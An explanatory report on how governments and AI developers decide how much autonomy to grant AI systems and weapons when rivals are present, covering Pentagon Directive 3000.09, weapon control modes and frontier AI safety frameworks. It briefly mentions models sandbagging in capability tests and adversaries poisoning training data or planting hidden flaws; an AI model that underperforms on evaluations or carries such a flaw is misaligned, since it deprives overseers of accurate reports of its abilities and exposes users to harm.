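# How much capability and autonomy to grant AI systems when rivals and adversaries are present

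## What is being decided, and who are the rivals?

Governments and companies that build or buy artificial intelligence (AI) systems must decide how much those systems may do. An air force decides whether a drone may fire without its pilot's consent. A software company decides whether its model may only answer questions, or may also run programs, spend money and send messages. Any owner has to weigh the usefulness of such permissions against the damage a mistake could do. Most owners also have competitors who face the same decision, and some have enemies who would try to turn the system against them. What these rivals do, or seem about to do, affects which permissions look prudent. Armed forces have faced this problem longest, because for decades they have used weapons that find and attack targets without a person choosing each one. Most of the vocabulary and cases come from them.

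### Four decisions in one phrase

How much AI to use is at least four separate decisions. The first is the system's capability, or what it can do if nothing stops it, which engineers mostly determine when they build or train it. The second is its tools and access, meaning the software, data, networks, money or weapons its owner gives it. The third is its autonomy, or how far it may choose and act without a person's approval. The fourth is who can stop it once it is running, which requires a particular person, a working link to the system and enough time to use it.

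An AI system can be highly capable with little autonomy, or the reverse. A program that forecasts share prices accurately can't make a losing trade until someone links it to a brokerage account, while a crude trading rule with an account and no supervisor can quickly empty it. The Pentagon faced a harder case with the Low-Cost Autonomous Attack System, a small flying munition that it developed after the 1991 Gulf War to hunt mobile missile launchers. *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021), by the former US deputy defence secretary Robert Work, describes the project. The weapon could fly some 70 miles, search 62 square miles and destroy whatever matched its library of targets. Its tests succeeded, but officials never fielded it because they feared that, with no operator able to call it off, it would hit the wrong thing, especially on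 longer and wider searches. A data link would have given an operator that control, but it would also have cost money and opened new vulnerabilities.

### One gun, several settings

The Phalanx, a gun that many warships carry as a last defence against missiles, shows how much the permission given to a weapon can vary while the machine stays the same. The U.S. Navy's fact file *MK 15* (2021) describes a radar-guided 20-millimetre weapon that detects, evaluates, tracks and engages targets automatically. *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2017), a survey by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), lists three checks the gun makes: whether the object is coming closer, whether its path would end at the ship, and how fast it is moving. The gun engages only objects within a preset range of speeds, which the crew can adjust.

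In manual mode the computer identifies a threat and recommends firing, and a sailor fires. In automatic mode the computer runs the whole sequence, from searching for a target to checking that it has been destroyed. Supervised use is a form of automatic mode in which the gun works by itself while an operator watches and can call off the attack. SIPRI assumes that guns of this type are normally used this way because they are the last line of defence.

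Specialists name these arrangements by where the person stands relative to the "loop" of sensing, deciding and acting. With a human *in the loop*, a person must approve each action before it happens. With a human *on the loop*, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. With a human *out of the loop*, nobody can watch and step in. Scharre (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, a study for the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security, gives the household thermostat as an everyday example of the last arrangement, since the owner finds out how it behaved only after coming home. Scharre focuses on the time between when a system starts to go wrong and when a person can correct it, because damage accumulates during that time.

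By that measure, a ship's gun can move from one category to another simply because time is short, even if nobody changes its settings. National Security Journal, a defence news site, reports that a Houthi anti-ship missile came within one nautical mile of the American destroyer USS *Gravely* before the crew destroyed it with a Phalanx. A missile flying at 250 metres a second, about the speed of an airliner, covers that distance in roughly seven seconds. Leys (2018), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Crises*, argues that a supervisor becomes irrelevant, or even a danger to the ship, once events move too fast for people to react. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), argues that without at least a few seconds to think, the person in the loop can only rubber-stamp the decision. ARI wants a minimum time for human review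 but would exempt time-critical defensive systems, which leave the least time for it.

Commanders also change the setting to suit the circumstances. According to SIPRI, on ships that carry Aegis, the US Navy's larger system of radar, computers and missiles, they reserve the full automatic mode for self-defence against anti-ship cruise missiles. According to Work, both Aegis and the Army's Patriot missile batteries can quickly return to human control, which matters when friendly aircraft are in the area.

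When operators can easily change how much autonomy a weapon has, they can also easily make mistakes. On 2 April 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot crew saw an incoming missile on its display. It was a false track, probably caused by electromagnetic interference. The operator either did not know or had forgotten that the battery was in auto-fire mode, and brought it to "ready" without realizing that this would make it fire. It fired at once, and its missile hit a US Navy F/A-18 and killed the pilot. Scharre, who recounts the case, notes that Army investigators still could not explain why the missile went for that aircraft.

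### Why the labels are in dispute

Few specialists are content with the three labels. Leys reports that the Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, objects that they draw attention to the computer, when what matters is how the person and the computer divide the work. That division can change several times within one mission. A pilot might leave navigation to the aircraft, share the choice of target with it, and decide alone when to fire, so no single label fits the whole mission.

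Governments also define autonomous weapons differently, so two allies with the same weapon could disagree about whether it is autonomous. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons requires "appropriate" human judgment, but not a human in or on the loop. It counts a weapon as autonomous if it can select and engage targets on its own once a person has activated it, so a Phalanx gun in automatic mode is an autonomous weapon under supervision. British doctrine, since withdrawn, kept the word "autonomous" for machines able to understand higher-level intent and classed the same gun as "automated", as Tom Watts told the UK Parliament in *Written Evidence (AIW0014)*.

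Another dispute concerns the difference between what a system can do and what it is permitted to do. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (2026) gives the example of the Altius, a drone from the American arms company Anduril that can carry out an entire mission by itself. Anduril has marketed it with an operator on the loop, but in a 2023 interview the company's chief executive described an operator who makes the final call on each target, which puts that person in the loop. The drone is engineered to be autonomous and is semi-autonomous only because of the instructions for its use, so new instructions would be enough to change that.

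People disagree even about what counts as an autonomous weapon. *Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, another Washington think tank, argues that software which merges sensor data, assigns targets and decides when to strike should itself count as one, whatever drone or missile delivers the explosive. This makes sense, since the decision to strike may well be made in that software, but the definition would also cover a great deal of command software that no one now thinks of as a weapon.

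### Rivals and adversaries

A rival competes for the same lead, market or advantage, while an adversary tries to make the system fail or to harm its owner. Scharre contrasts weapons with nuclear power stations and spacecraft, which everyone involved wants to work and where accidents are the main worry. A weapon has to work while intelligent people try to jam it, feed it false data or exploit its predictable behavior.

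Russia is currently both an adversary and a rival. It is an adversary to Ukraine, where its forces jam the radio links that most drones depend on, and a drone that loses its link may crash. It is a military rival to the United States, which is not fighting it. CSIS argues that Russian forces learn from every use of autonomous systems in Ukraine, and that the Americans can't match that pace by deliberating, so they should start experimenting now. That argument puts pressure on American decisions even if no one interferes with American drones.

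Commercial rivals, and possibly an adversary, were involved in the crash of 6 May 2010, when the Dow Jones index of US shares fell by nearly 10 percent within minutes. Regulators traced the start to an automated order that sold in 20 minutes what would normally take several hours. High-speed trading programs belonging to competing firms then reacted to the order and to each other, driving prices down further. The programs could harm rival firms without anyone intending it, and such firms seldom show one another their algorithms. In April 2015 US prosecutors charged a London trader with using algorithms to manipulate the market, which Scharre classes as "behavioral hacking", the exploitation of other systems' predictable responses. The trader pleaded guilty the next year, but it is unclear how much he contributed to the crash, and independent researchers point to several causes.

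Stock exchanges now have circuit breakers that halt trading when prices fall too fast, but Scharre notes that war has no outside referee who could install one.

### The vocabulary of threats and crises

When the rivals are armed states, the older idea of deterrence becomes relevant. Deterrence means preventing an action by making the other side expect to lose more than it gains from it. *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* (Lonergan, 2025) follows the strategist Thomas Schelling in adding that the other side must also believe it will escape punishment if it complies. A landlord who plans to evict a tenant regardless can't use the threat of eviction to make him pay the rent.

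Resolve is how willing an actor is to fight or endure losses over an issue. It is distinct from strength, as the United States found in Vietnam, where a much weaker opponent outlasted it. Credibility is how far others believe that an actor will carry out a threat or promise. The French president Charles de Gaulle questioned American credibility in 1961 when he asked John F. Kennedy whether the United States would really trade New York for Paris. States try to answer such doubts with acts that a bluffer would be unwilling to take, either by spending resources up front (sunk costs) or by making it painful to back down later (tying hands).

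Escalation is a rise in the intensity or scope of a conflict. Governments sometimes choose it, as Germany's leaders did in 1917 when they resumed unrestricted submarine warfare, accepting that the United States would probably join the war. Escalation is inadvertent when one side acts deliberately but does not expect the other to see the act as crossing a line. In 1950 American commanders drove north through Korea towards the Chinese border and were surprised when China attacked in force. Escalation is accidental when it results from an act that nobody in authority intended. In August 1940 German crews who had lost their way bombed London against orders, and Britain responded by bombing Berlin. The Patriot crew's mistake in Iraq in 2003 could have led to similar retaliation if the aircraft had belonged to a wary neighbour.

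Crisis stability means that neither side gains by striking first in a crisis. The Middle East lacked it in June 1967, when Egypt's air force was exposed on its airfields and Israel destroyed most of the planes on the first day of the war. A security dilemma arises when steps one side takes for its own safety make the other less safe and prompt a response. For example, a householder buys a large dog after a burglary, and an innocent neighbour feels threatened by the dog and buys one too.

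### Settings that the other side cannot see

Suppose two destroyers from unfriendly navies pass within missile range of each other. A captain who thinks the other ship's missiles will launch on a computer's judgment has good reason to put her own defences in automatic mode. If she thinks a person must approve each launch, she probably has more time, and automatic mode mainly adds the risk of hitting an airliner. The other captain reasons the same way about her, so each one's best choice depends on whether the other ship is in automatic mode.

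Inspection would be of limited help. An Altius whose operator has the final say looks exactly like one whose operator doesn't, and a crew can change the mode of an Aegis or a Patriot in moments, so a verified setting may soon be out of date. Newer AI adds another difficulty, because even its engineers struggle to trace how a model reached a given output. Lonergan argues that if a state hands decisions to AI, or if its opponent suspects that it has and doubts that anyone can take them back, the assurance half of the deterrent threat weakens, because the opponent can't be sure that restraint will earn restraint. She also notes that the United States and China have struggled to agree on what human control of a weapon means.

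Asking a rival whether it has launched an attack would not settle the question. On 26 September 1983, a Soviet warning system reported five incoming American missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged that nobody would start a nuclear war with only five missiles, and reported a malfunction. He was right. Sunlight on clouds had caused the false alarm. Scharre points out that Moscow could have called Washington on their hotline, but a denial would have been uninformative because an American government that had launched would also have denied it.

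Estimates of rivals' capabilities made in calmer times are also uncertain. CSIS states that no one has yet fielded true end-to-end autonomy on individual drones, but later in the same paper it states that Russia is fielding fully autonomous systems, and uses this to argue for faster American experiments. Just Security's account of the Russian V2U, a drone that can reportedly choose and attack targets by itself, relies on Ukrainian intelligence. Russia's picture of American weapons can't be much clearer. Just Security interprets the Pentagon's directive as authorising no offensive, fully autonomous weapons at present, but found no direct statement from the Pentagon that it isn't using any.

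## How do governments limit autonomy in weapons and military AI?

The United States has published its rules on autonomous weapons in more detail than most countries, which makes them the easiest to examine. The main one is Directive 3000.09, which binds the armed services and the rest of the Pentagon. Ashton Carter, then deputy defence secretary, issued it in November 2012 as a safety rule, and it largely remains one. Its purpose, in a passage the Federation of American Scientists quoted at the time, was to minimise failures "that could lead to unintended engagements", meaning attacks on people or things nobody meant to hit.

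The Pentagon reissued Directive 3000.09 in January 2023. The reasons included advances in technology, changes in the world and a requirement to renew directives periodically, according to *DoD Announces Update to DoD Directive 3000.09, 'Autonomy In Weapon Systems'*. Michael Horowitz, the official who led the rewrite, told reporters it was "not a major policy change", Inside Defense reported.

### Who picks the target

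The Department of Defense's current directive, *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), classifies weapons by whether the weapon or an operator selects the targets. An autonomous weapon selects its own targets, even if a person supervises it and can override it. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected. A specific target group can be a particular formation of enemy tanks, but not all tanks of a given model.

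Suppose an officer sends an armed drone over a valley. If she has chosen three particular tanks as targets, the drone is semi-autonomous, even if its software found the tanks, ranked them and will time the shot. If she has instead set it to destroy any tank of a certain model there, it is autonomous, because the software will select which tanks to hit. The Low-Cost Autonomous Attack System would also be autonomous.

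The Pentagon's line between semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons depends partly on how crews use them. Some homing missiles begin to look for a target only after launch. The Pentagon counts these as semi-autonomous as long as crews use them in ways that maximise the chance that only the chosen targets are in view when the seeker switches on. These tactics do not guarantee that no other target will be in view.

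The directive does not cover several kinds of system: cyber weapons, mines, unarmed vehicles, and anything that is not a weapon system. The exclusion of cyber weapons is striking because they have already done large-scale harm. In CNAS's *Setting the Rules for AI Warfare* (2026), Scharre notes that Stuxnet, a program that attacked Iranian centrifuges, also infected computers in 150 countries, although its built-in safeguards prevented wider damage. NotPetya, a Russian program aimed at Ukraine, had no such safeguards and did $10 billion of damage worldwide. The exclusion of anything that is not a weapon system matters particularly for AI, because software that only recommends targets to an officer may not count as a weapon. CSIS's proposal to treat targeting software as a weapon would close that gap.

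### "Appropriate" judgment

Above all, the directive requires designers to build these weapons so that commanders and operators can "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It sets no minimum level. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for members of the US Congress, cites a 2018 US government paper that calls "appropriate" a flexible term. On that reading, the right level of judgment can differ between weapons, types of warfare, and even functions of a single weapon.

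Under the directive, a commander exercises human judgment by deciding how, when, where and why to use a weapon. Nobody has to control the weapon manually or approve each shot after that. The directive therefore requires human judgment but not a human in or on the loop. American policy also doesn't prohibit lethal autonomous weapons, although news reports have often claimed that it does.

Other requirements are more concrete. A weapon must finish its attack within the time and area that its commander intended, or else stop or get further input from an operator. Testers must show that it works against "adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures". Engineers must be able to reprogram it quickly. Its controls must make clear which actions the operator performs and which the system performs, which might have helped the Patriot operator in Iraq.

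The directive accepts some risk of unintended attacks. Its definition of failure covers jamming, decoys and false signals as well as software errors and human mistakes. It defines minimising failure as reducing unintended attacks to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", and rules out achieving the lowest possible risk by never engaging. It gives no figure for an acceptable level.

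### Two reviews, four exemptions and a waiver

The strictest part of the directive requires senior officials to approve an autonomous weapon twice, before formal development begins and again before the services field it. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve it both times. The under secretary for research and engineering must also approve development, and the under secretary for acquisition must also approve fielding.

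The first review mostly covers design and plans. Officials check that the weapon will allow appropriate human judgment, that its design accounts for the risk to anyone who is not a target, that a plan exists to test it against enemy interference, and that lawyers have done a preliminary review. By the second review, the services must have demonstrated most of this. Operators must have adequate training and doctrine, lawyers must have completed their review, and someone must be monitoring for changes in the surroundings or the data that could make the weapon fail.

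An approved American weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, targets or surroundings change substantially, or if enemy countermeasures turn out to be substantially different from what its designers expected. An adversary can therefore trigger a new review by adapting, at least on paper.

Four kinds of weapon are exempt from the senior review. The first is semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode. The second is supervised autonomous weapons that defend crewed vehicles, or bases with people in them, against "time-critical or saturation attacks". In a saturation attack, the enemy sends more missiles or drones at once than the defenders can deal with one at a time. The Phalanx gun in supervised use is an example of this second kind. The third is supervised autonomous weapons that protect uncrewed vehicles on operations, and the fourth is autonomous systems that use non-lethal,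 non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against equipment.

Under these exemptions, supervised weapons may select only materiel as targets, so a gun that selected people would need both approvals even if it were guarding a base. Exempt weapons must still meet the requirements on testing, training and human judgment, and a commander who wants to use one outside the terms of its exemption must first get the senior officials' approval.

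Any of the four senior officials involved in the review may ask the deputy defence secretary to waive it in cases of "urgent military need". The directive doesn't define urgency and sets no time limit. The U.S. Congress' *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061* now requires the defence secretary to notify the defence committees within 30 days of any waiver, giving the reason, a description of the weapon and the expected duration. The committees learn of a waiver after the fact and have no veto under that section.

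According to the Congressional Research Service, two earlier laws require notice of any change to the directive within 30 days and, until the end of 2029, a yearly report on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. The public gets much less information. Senior officials have not confirmed whether the United States has developed such weapons, so outsiders can't tell how strict the reviewers are or whether they have reviewed any weapons.

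### The missing update

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) on AI in national security. It replaced a Biden-era memorandum and gave the defence secretary 90 days to issue an updated Directive 3000.09, which he must review every year. The memorandum argues for moving quickly partly because of competitors, which it says continued to deploy autonomous technologies "with little regard for appropriate human oversight" while earlier administrations imposed "undue bureaucracy".

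The memorandum directs the drafters to serve two policies that could conflict: removing unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment, and adopting only AI that is reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. Controllability here means the ability to monitor a system and its results and to "take corrective action as needed". A supervisor on the loop would satisfy that definition, so nobody would have to approve an attack in advance.

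*What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, contains separate assessments of the memorandum by two former officials. Michael Horowitz, who had led the 2023 rewrite of the directive, found more continuity than change. He thought a new directive was sensible because the technology moves so fast, but said that everything depended on its contents, which were unknown. Vinh Nguyen, the National Security Agency's former chief responsible AI officer, wanted Congress to write the revised rules into law. He read the memorandum partly as a response to the Pentagon's dispute with the AI company Anthropic, which had refused to drop a contractual bar on using its model in lethal autonomous weapons.

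The deadline fell in early September, as NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* noted. Neither the Pentagon nor the press appears to have published a new directive by early December 2026, so we can't tell whether one exists or what it would change. The Pentagon could have issued one without publishing it, in which case the defence committees should know, because the law requires the Pentagon to notify them. For everyone else, the 2023 text remains the best available guide.

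Only months earlier, the Pentagon had handled a revised doctrine on targeting the same way. It approved the doctrine, the official procedure for deciding what American forces fire at, in April without a public announcement, and has not released it even though it is unclassified. Bloomberg obtained a copy, and NDTV carried its account in June. A new chapter on the future describes current practice as "human in the loop", with a person initiating actions, and foresees systems in which AI initiates them while people monitor. It adds that the speed of war and the advances of adversaries "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems".

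The same doctrine warns against over-reliance on AI without human oversight, acknowledges "serious moral and legal dilemmas" and calls for clear ethical guidelines, but supplies none. It also leaves commanders responsible for obeying the law of war whatever tools they use. Its sentence about what the future may require doesn't authorise any weapon, and a completely autonomous one would still need the two approvals required by the 2023 directive, or a waiver. But officers learn from doctrine what their superiors expect, and this passage leads them to expect a change.

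A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that the department "ensures that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that its AI does not select or strike targets by itself. That may well describe current practice with AI accurately, but it is a stronger commitment than anything in Directive 3000.09, and the directive would not prevent the department from abandoning it.

### A command for uncrewed weapons

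On 30 September Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command, a single headquarters under a four-star officer that would bring together the military's scattered drone programmes. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reported that the Pentagon wants to send the president its choice of commander by 7 January 2027 and to have the command working at a basic level by 1 October.

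The command's approved mission is to build "scalable, cost-effective unmanned capabilities" quickly with industry and to win "the cost exchange", which means making the enemy spend more on defence than the attack costs. This mission is mostly about quantity and price, and cheap remotely piloted drones would fit it, so the command's name doesn't by itself imply a decision to remove people from targeting. The command would still give autonomous weapons a powerful advocate. CSIS reports that the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, an existing Pentagon body for this work, started in late 2025 with $225 million and that its 2027 budget request was about $54 billion.

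Congress may not approve the new combatant command, which needs legislation. Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous* describes support for it in the annual defence bill as tenuous. According to the memo that Vincent obtained, the defence secretary can delegate his existing authority if no legislation passes.

### What ten officials told the auditors

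The best recent evidence of how weapons programmes apply written rules comes from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. Its 14 October 2026 review, *Artificial Intelligence*, examines the Pentagon's "Responsible AI" policy, a set of principles and six broad tenets that officials developed from 2019 onwards. The principles and tenets are weaker than Directive 3000.09. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, called the tenets a memo and "not a department instruction" in *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, an NPR story carried by the Arizona station KJZZ.

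The auditors questioned ten officials from different parts of the Pentagon, each working on one AI project. Some of the projects identify targets automatically, while others process surveillance or help with tactical decisions. Six officials said their teams had identified risks in using the system in an operational environment. Four said their project's requirements were not aligned with the tenets. Three didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment, as the tenets encourage. Most had taken at least first steps towards following the tenets, and some projects were at an early stage.

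The answer about monitoring is the most worrying, because under Directive 3000.09 a weapon can't pass its second senior review unless a monitoring regime is in place. But it doesn't show that anyone broke the directive, because the ten projects included tools that are not weapons, and an early project may not yet have reached that review. The auditors also selected the ten projects, which are a small share of the 378 uses of AI that the Pentagon reported in February, so the proportions are weak evidence about the rest. Finding risks isn't a bad sign either, since a team that had found none would be harder to trust.

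The wider findings are better supported because they draw on records and staffing figures as well as opinions. In April 2026, 29 of the 64 tasks in the Pentagon's 2022 plan for Responsible AI remained incomplete, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026). Only three of the ten posts in the responsible division were filled in February. A council where the services discuss such problems stopped meeting in late 2024 and resumed in August 2025. Officials from four parts of the Pentagon said they had run into difficulties during the break that cooperation could have eased. The directive requires reviewers to check that any AI in a new weapon is consistent with the plan, so these shortcomings affect weapons too.

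The meaning of Responsible AI has also shifted. According to the GAO, the Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy clarified that the term means using models free of usage restrictions that could limit lawful military applications. This definition concerns what a model's maker may forbid, and has little to do with whether the model works or who oversees it. The Pentagon accepted the auditors' two recommendations, to give the council a formal charter and to act on staffing, but had carried out neither by 22 October.

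### Other governments

Few other governments have published anything as specific, and what their diplomats declare can differ a good deal from what their forces reportedly do.

British policy is the closest to American policy. In a 2022 statement on AI in defence, the Ministry of Defence insisted on "context-appropriate human involvement" in any weapon that identifies, selects and attacks targets. That could mean real-time supervision by a person or limits that people set beforehand. Like the American standard of "appropriate" judgment, the phrase rules out a weapon fielded without any thought about human control, but it doesn't settle whether most other weapons are acceptable.

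China has taken a position that sounds stricter but may restrict less. In a 2018 paper for United Nations talks, it proposed defining lethal autonomous weapons by five features, including the absence of human control throughout the task, no way to stop the weapon once it has started, and an ability to learn that takes it beyond what people expect. Hardly any commander would want such a weapon, and a drone with an off switch would fall outside the definition even if it chose all its own targets. Chinese delegates that year also favoured a ban on using these weapons but not on developing them. The Chinese armed forces write of the "intelligentization" of warfare, a term Scharre borrows for the coming change, so the diplomatic position doesn't imply a lack of interest in military AI.

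In the same talks, Russian diplomats accepted that people should keep control of weapons, but argued that each state should decide how and that direct control was only one option. Reports about the V2U drone suggest that this position leaves considerable latitude. CSIS attributes Russia's progress with the drone partly to the lack of Western-style ethical and regulatory limits, but cites no Russian rule on this.

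Ukraine has a strong reason to want autonomous drones because Russian jamming cuts their radio links. In 2023 Mykhailo Fedorov, then its minister for digital transformation, told the Associated Press that fully autonomous killer drones were a logical and inevitable next step. CSIS described a more cautious practice in 2026. Software that recognises targets and helps with navigation is routine, but a typical strike on either side still takes three to six people, including a pilot for each drone and a commander who decides whether to attack. Drones fly roughly 80 percent of strike missions on both sides, so the number of people needed has become a serious constraint, and CSIS regards software as the only solution.

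Requiring a person to approve each strike does not ensure careful review. In 2024 *+972 Magazine*, an Israeli-Palestinian outlet, cited Israeli intelligence officers who said that a program called Lavender had marked tens of thousands of people in Gaza as suspected militants, and that officers sometimes spent about 20 seconds on a name before authorising a strike. The army denied using AI to identify militants and described the tool as a database that helps analysts cross-check intelligence. If the officers' account is right, a person still approved each strike. Directive 3000.09 would probably not cover such a program, because a list of names is not a weapon system.

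### The enemy as a reason

American documents cite the adversary as a reason both for caution and for more autonomy. Directive 3000.09 mostly treats the enemy as someone who will jam, deceive or hack a weapon, and therefore requires tougher tests. It relaxes senior review because of the enemy only for defence against fast or massed attacks and in rare waivers. The defensive exemptions are justified by an event the crew can see, such as missiles coming towards the ship.

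More recent texts appeal to competitors' work on AI, which is harder to observe. The Congressional Research Service reports that officials have said the United States "may be compelled" to develop lethal autonomous weapons if its competitors do. NSPM-11 treats competitors' conduct as established and gives no examples. The targeting doctrine refers generally to adversaries' "advances in AI". None of the three indicates how much autonomy in a rival's weapons would justify a given level in American ones, or for which missions. Since outsiders can't reliably tell how much autonomy a drone has, almost any report about a rival could be used as justification.

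The case for more autonomy has merit. CNAS's Scharre expects drone swarms to overwhelm people's ability to respond, and defenders to answer with more autonomy of their own. Jamming strengthens the case, and autonomous machines can also spare lives on the side that uses them. CSIS notes that 155 aircraft were involved in the effort to rescue the two crew members of an American F-15E that Iran shot down in April 2026.

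Scharre also makes many of the arguments against autonomy. An enemy can poison a system's training data, plant a hidden flaw in the system, or leave false information where the system will find it. The enemy gains more by fooling a system that makes more of the decisions. Errors can also lead an army to stop using a weapon. After a Patriot battery shot down a second friendly aircraft in 2003, the Americans in effect stopped using the Patriot for the rest of the invasion of Iraq.

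Hegseth maintains that the risks of "moving too slowly outweigh the impacts of imperfect alignment". Even if he is right, looser rules would not necessarily bring more speed. Scharre thinks the real obstacles to military AI are slow purchasing, rigid bureaucracy and a culture that dislikes change. The GAO's findings support this view. Six of the ten parts of the Pentagon it surveyed wanted more sharing of tools and good practice on responsible AI, which would help them apply the tenets, but the office meant to provide it was seven people short. No public evidence shows that the senior review has delayed a weapon American forces needed. The threat from adversaries is therefore the strongest argument for autonomy in ship and base defences, which the directive already exempts, and a weaker reason to relax the rules for weapons that search for targets.

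## How do AI developers decide what to release, to whom and with which tools?

Directive 3000.09 applies once someone proposes a particular weapon. The companies that build the most capable AI models have to make release decisions earlier, usually without knowing what a customer will do, because the same model can draft a shopping list or look for security holes in a bank's software. Many follow their own written policies. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, compares twelve such policies, including those of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft.

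Some of these companies now also have legal duties. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers laws such as the European Union's AI Act, while a separate document, which OpenAI can rewrite, sets out the company's own approach to the most serious risks.

### From a test to a safeguard

A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability at which a developer has said it will add safeguards or hold back. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets thresholds in three fields: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and the use of AI to speed up AI research. OpenAI includes a field only if it can identify a plausible way for a model to cause severe harm, which it defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The harm must also be one that people could not have caused in the same way with existing tools, such as those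 available in 2021.

When OpenAI wants to know how far a new model could help someone make a biological weapon, its staff try to draw out everything the model can do and compare the results with two written levels. The model is at High if it gives a person with only basic training meaningful help in creating a known threat. It is at Critical if it could help an expert develop a new and highly dangerous threat, or could do all the engineering itself once connected to the right equipment.

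The level determines which safeguards a model needs. A model at High needs protection against theft during development, and against misuse before outsiders can use it. A model at Critical needs safeguards throughout development, because it could do great harm without ever leaving the company. OpenAI had not worked out what those safeguards should be when it published the framework, so the framework requires it to "halt further development" at Critical until it has specified them.

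OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, an internal panel of company leaders, recommends which safeguards a model needs. OpenAI's leadership can accept or reject the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decisions. The framework gives nobody outside the company a veto. The Pentagon's reviewers also belong to the organisation that wants the weapon, but the Pentagon doesn't lose revenue to a competitor when they refuse one.

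Release decisions depend heavily on how a model is tested. A model might perform worse in a test than in use, which engineers call sandbagging. If OpenAI can't overcome this, it assumes a cautious upper estimate of the model's ability. Test results also depend on the tools that testers supply. OpenAI defines part of its Critical level for cyberattacks in terms of a "tool-augmented model", since a model that can only chat is much less dangerous than the same model with a computer to run programs on.

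Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), last revised in July, relies less on fixed lists of controls. Anthropic found it too rigid to specify controls for future models, and now describes the argument a developer should be able to make. For one threshold, the developer should show that small teams won't become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe by using or stealing the model. This approach adapts better to new models, but a company can more easily satisfy it with a weak argument. Anthropic acknowledges that actors may have very different ideas of good risk assessment.

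Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research has been especially hard to define. The company will treat it as met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if AI progress reaches double its earlier pace and automation plausibly accounts for much of the change. Anthropic reworded the definition in April and again in July. Under the July version, it would not count the threshold as met if AI tools greatly sped up research but other factors kept the overall pace level, because nothing would suggest that progress was about to accelerate out of control. On that reading, AI could do a very large share of the company's research without meeting the threshold.

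At Anthropic, a Responsible Scaling Officer approves the relevant decisions on development and release. The board approves changes to the Responsible Scaling Policy after consulting the Long Term Benefit Trust, which can demand an outside review of the company's risk reports. Outside reviewers see those reports almost in full and may publish their criticisms, but they can't block a release.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* uses "critical capability levels", each with its own safeguards, and the company added "tracked" levels in April 2026. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an independent analysis, welcomed the additions but called the new governance section thin and found that the company still relied on its own judgement, with little outside accountability.

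### Promises that depend on competitors

A developer that holds back a model loses sales and research time, and a less careful competitor may create the same danger anyway. OpenAI and Anthropic have both allowed for this. OpenAI's requirements apply unless a competitor behaves badly, while Anthropic's strictest commitments apply only when it is clearly ahead or its competitors behave well.

In *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI writes that it "may adjust" its requirements if another developer releases "a high-risk system without comparable safeguards". It would first "rigorously confirm" that the risks had changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and determine that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards "at a level more protective", presumably than the competitor's.

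The condition about overall risk is the hardest to apply. If a criminal can already get help from a competitor's unguarded model, a second unguarded model may add little, so OpenAI could loosen its safeguards and still meet the condition. This reasoning fails for harm a model causes without being asked, because a second badly behaved system adds to the damage from the first. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause when OpenAI published it.

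In its first policy, from September 2023, Anthropic promised to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if they outgrew its ability to follow its own safety procedures (quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*). Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that promise. The current version separates Anthropic's own plans from stricter recommendations for the whole industry, and Anthropic writes that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

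What remains of the pause is in an appendix and covers "highly capable" models, meaning roughly those that reach the threshold for automated AI research. If Anthropic has or will soon have such a model, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay development and release until it can strongly argue that it has contained the risk of catastrophe. It will end the delay early if it no longer believes it has "a significant lead". If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk, it will match or exceed their overall precautions, and delay until it does. If a single competitor adopts a better precaution that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it but won't necessarily delay.

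None of these commitments covers a close race with a careless competitor, which is the situation Anthropic gives as its reason for the change. For that case, it says only that it "would strongly consider pausing". It also expects that it often won't know enough to tell which situation it is in.

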